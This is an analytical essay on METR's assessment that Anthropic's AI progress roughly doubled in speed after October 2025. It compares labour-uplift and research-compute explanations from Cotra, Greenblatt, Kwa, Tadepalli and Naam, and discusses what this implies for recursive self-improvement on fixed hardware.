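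The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests on one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress had sped up by a factor of about two on tasks with clear answers, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

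Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

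Before METR's assessment, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the Mythos jump might have come from an unusually large training run, in which case progress would later slow down again. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The same article suggested that Anthropic might optimise its models for its internal tests, and the lower figure for all developers does not rule this out.

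METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". The redacted passages cover METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit and its analysis of bottlenecks, the two parts that bear most directly on whether capital still limits progress.

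Anthropic's private estimate was not far from METR's. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. In the private version of that report, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

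### Cotra's estimate of the labour uplift

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's calculation begins with effective compute, which grows through better software and larger training runs. Researchers speed up only the software part. If software normally supplies two thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double, since two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2. If software supplies half, it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

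Software progress also needs compute for experiments. Cotra assumed a Cobb-Douglas function that weights labour and compute equally. If compute stays on its usual path, the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Cotra raised this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. If research input normally doubles every year, which is just enough to keep software progress steady, then making software improve 2.5 times as fast takes an initial labour uplift of about 6. As ideas get harder to find, holding that pace takes an uplift of about 10 after three months and about 50 after a year. Cotra's figure therefore fits an acceleration that AI has been driving for only a few months. If AI had been driving it for the whole year, the uplift would have to be far higher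 than anyone has reported.

An uplift of ten here means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. This is worth much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because people in large teams get in each other's way. Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

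These reports deserve less weight than their agreement suggests. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and said its own research showed how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. People may also be answering a different question from Cotra's. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that people naturally consider how long their present work would take without AI. Because they have moved towards tasks that AI does well, he wrote, this might give a speed-up of anywhere from 3 to 20 times. He put the real speed-up in engineering at about 1.6 times.

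### Greenblatt's and Kwa's earlier estimates

Greenblatt worked out what a large uplift would do after Anthropic reported that its staff considered themselves four times as productive with Mythos Preview. His model, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is:

S = L<sup>0.55</sup> × C<sup>0.45</sup>

S is the speed of software progress, L is the labour uplift and C is compute for experiments, all relative to a starting value of 1. With four times the labour and the same compute, software improves about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributed two thirds of AI progress to software, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress would take a labour uplift of 5.3.

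He did not believe the fourfold figure. His own low-confidence guess was 1.55, which implies overall progress at only about 1.2 times the usual speed. The weights are guesses too, and he considered values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Doubling overall progress would take an uplift of 3.7 at a labour weight of 0.7, and 21 at a weight of 0.3.

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate uplift from data on how much code Anthropic's staff produce, rather than from guesses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, these assumptions give an uplift of the square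 root of 8, or 2.83.

The uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work, and stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for most plausible values. If code replaces other work easily, researchers spend more of their day coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding less than eight times as productive. If it replaces other work poorly, they spend less of their day coding, so AI must have made each hour more than eight times as productive and freed a lot of time for everything else. Kwa lowered his central estimate to 2.5 because AI probably helps more with unimportant code than with important code.

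The larger weakness is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for their tasks when they used AI. Correcting for this would reduce Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

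With Greenblatt's weights and unchanged compute, before ideas become any harder to find, the estimates compare as follows:

| Source of the labour uplift | Labour uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, April | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate, July | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Amount needed to double overall progress | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
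| Informal staff reports, November | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The estimates that don't rely on staff reports fall well short of the uplift needed for a doubling. Models improved quickly between April and October, so the uplift may have risen to that level. If it didn't, something besides labour must have contributed.

### Tadepalli's reply

Research compute is the obvious candidate to explain Anthropic's acceleration. On 28 November, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. One of the employees METR interviewed said researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

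Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. Another chip is then worth more, because there are more good ideas to test. In Greenblatt's model, the value of one more chip is proportional to (L/C)<sup>0.55</sup>, where L is research labor and C is compute. If chips cost the same as before, and faster progress is worth as much as before, the company should add chips until this value returns to its old level, which happens when compute has also grown fourfold.

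Software progress is then four times as fast, and the additional compute accounts for 45% of the gain, measured in doublings. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. This reduces AI's share to 44% and attributes 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

This also changes Cotra's result. If compute grows as much as labour, a labour uplift of 2.5 is enough to make software progress 2.5 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's central estimate in July was a labour uplift of 2.5. Tadepalli's explanation therefore doesn't require researchers to have become five or ten times as productive.

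The public version of METR's assessment leaves open whether faster growth in experiment compute contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, lists the only two statements Tadepalli found in the assessment about compute for research and development. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and it expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this forecast but thinks it holds because Anthropic can get more compute when it needs it. If he is right, the lack of a bottleneck depends on Anthropic's money and on how many chips its suppliers have left to sell.

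He also suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of the additional compute, since the chips would have been much less useful without AI to supply the ideas. If AI's contribution is defined that way, both 80% and 44% could be correct. The definition makes little difference to a history of the acceleration, but it is important for predicting an explosion on installed hardware, where AI would keep supplying ideas without additional chips.

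Tadepalli finds it implausible that labour's weight is large enough to support METR's figure. If labour had a weight of 0.9 and compute only 0.1, compute would account for little of the acceleration. But companies that divide their budgets sensibly spend on each input roughly in proportion to its contribution, and Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. Labour's weight should therefore be below 0.55.

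### What another chip costs

The weakest assumption in Tadepalli's calculation is that chips cost the same however many Anthropic uses, and he concedes that it is probably false. To give its researchers more compute, the company has to outbid someone else for chips or divert them from serving its own customers, so the cost of each additional chip should rise.

Let the marginal cost rise by a factor of 2<sup>e</sup> each time research compute doubles. The company then adds chips only until their value falls to this higher cost, and AI's share of the gain from labour and compute together is (0.55 + e)/(1 + e). The table shows what happens when AI makes researchers four times as productive. The last column applies the result to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, as Tadepalli did:

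| Rise in marginal cost when research compute doubles | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 85% | 68% |
| No chips available at any price | None | 100% | 80% |

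Tadepalli emphasises that the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling for AI's share of the gain from labour and compute together to reach 80%. He finds that if labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples. But his headline result is just as sensitive to the cost. AI's share of the whole acceleration falls below half only if the marginal cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling, and few markets for scarce equipment are that flexible.

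The marginal cost of compute determines how much capital limits progress. If it stays nearly flat, another billion dollars buys almost as much research compute as the last billion did, and progress speeds up. If it rises steeply, the same money buys very little, and the limit is the supply of chips. A company can measure this cost directly, from the rent it pays for its most expensive chips or the revenue it gives up by taking chips from customers, while other quantities in the debate, such as the elasticity of substitution, have to be inferred from models.

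Public prices suggest that the marginal cost of compute rose fairly steeply. At the midpoints of Dylan Patel's figures, SpaceX charged about 2.6 times the usual price for chips that were ready to use. If the marginal cost rose that much while Anthropic's research compute quadrupled, it rose by a factor of about 1.6 with each doubling, and AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 59%. This estimate is very rough because demand from other companies also pushed up SpaceX's price.

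Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its spending had grown about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, when it reached $6.8 billion by Epoch AI's estimates. At that pace, the annual rate would have risen to about $32 billion, so actual spending was roughly a fifth above the trend. Only the spending above the trend can help explain an acceleration, because the earlier rate of progress already depended on fourfold growth.

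If research kept the same share of the total, research compute was also about a fifth above its trend. At a weight of 0.45, this increase explains about a tenth of the rise in software progress needed to double overall progress. Research used 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, so even if the company had stopped serving customers, research compute could have reached only about twice its trend, which would explain about a third of the rise.

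In Tadepalli's constant-marginal-cost case, research compute must be about 2.5 times its trend, which looks impossible on these figures. The trend comes from only two yearly totals, and spending is an imperfect guide to computing power. Still, Anthropic apparently added much less research compute than his model implies it should have. He would be surprised if slow management alone explained this, because he expects leading developers to review their compute allocation every month. A chip shortage is a better explanation, especially since Anthropic was already paying extra for short-term compute.

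Additional compute probably contributed to the acceleration, but less than Tadepalli's headline suggests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. The same figures going back to 2024 would show directly how far its research compute rose above the trend.

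### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, it might not be able to keep progress accelerating. In September, before METR's assessment appeared, Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve AI, but argued that each improvement helps too little with finding the next one.

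His estimate refers to a model by the Elasticity Institute, a new group of economists that Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* links to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to that paper, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index must increase the productivity of AI research by about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Survey answers from Anthropic's researchers implied that AI had made them four times as productive. That would be an increase of only 9% per point, and the paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high.

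If each point adds 9%, a fourfold uplift takes a rise of about 16 points. In this model, if the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, each point would add 1.5% to 3%, and the same 16 points would give an uplift of only 1.3 to 1.6. Greenblatt guessed 1.55 in April, so Naam's conclusion is reasonable for someone who shares Greenblatt's view of how useful AI was then.

Cotra's estimate would change the result, because a tenfold uplift over the same 16 points would be just about enough for acceleration to sustain itself. However, Anthropic's models have improved since then, and each further point raises the required uplift by 15%, to about twentyfold after five more points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that there is almost no evidence about how much each point helps, so the model gives neither side much support.

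Naam also argued that keeping up the present pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Anthropic's history fits this well. Its spending on compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and for most of that time this paid only for the steady rate of progress that METR used as its baseline. If funding stopped growing, AI would have to make up for the missing chips before it could speed up progress.

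Naam's claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration now looks weaker. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, which were not available to Naam, and those scores strengthen the case that Anthropic's progress sped up. Mowshowitz adds that METR found no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

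A faster pace does not refute Naam's main argument, because an acceleration that can't sustain itself can still double the speed of progress while a company keeps quadrupling its compute. Cotra's calculation has a similar difficulty, since the labour uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new speed. She still thinks it reasonable to expect rapid compounding, because better models should raise the uplift further. She also warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

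Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, was undecided about the explosion but thought it might not matter much in practice, because AI was already improving fast enough to become superhuman at most things.

### From growing compute to fixed hardware

METR's assessment is much better evidence about the present than about an intelligence explosion on hardware that is already installed. It covers one company during a period when training runs, experiments and the number of chips available to run AI researchers were all growing. Extrapolating to fixed hardware requires removing the effect of that growth.

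By Greenblatt's figures, if overall progress is twice as fast as it used to be, software contributes 1.67 times the old speed and larger training runs contribute the other 0.33. If training compute stopped growing, overall progress would immediately fall from 2 to 1.67 times the old speed, so most of the acceleration would remain at first.

Software progress would then be harder to sustain, because the compute for experiments would have stopped growing too. Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. To replace that with labour alone, AI would have to multiply researchers' productivity by about 2.5 every year, on top of any increase already needed because new ideas become harder to find.

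Kwa's method suggests that the uplift has sometimes grown that fast. Anthropic's output of code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Taking square roots gives uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. If the uplift kept growing at the rate it did between the first two quarters, it would multiply by more than five in a year, easily enough to replace the growth in compute. At the rate between the last two, it would multiply by only 1.9, which is not enough.

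Newer models continue to help, as METR's trial with Fable 5 showed, but Anthropic trained them while its compute was growing rapidly. On fixed hardware, better models would have to come from better software alone, so the uplift would probably rise more slowly than it did in 2026.

Anthropic's acceleration also doesn't show whether a shortage of experiments eventually caps progress. If the labour uplift is 10, labour and compute have equal weights, and the two are complements with an elasticity of 0.7, software progress is 2.4 times as fast and overall progress about twice as fast. Under Cobb-Douglas, the figures are 3.2 and 2.4. Both overall results lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The difference would be much clearer at an uplift of 100, where software progress would be about 4 times as fast with the lower elasticity and 10 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas.
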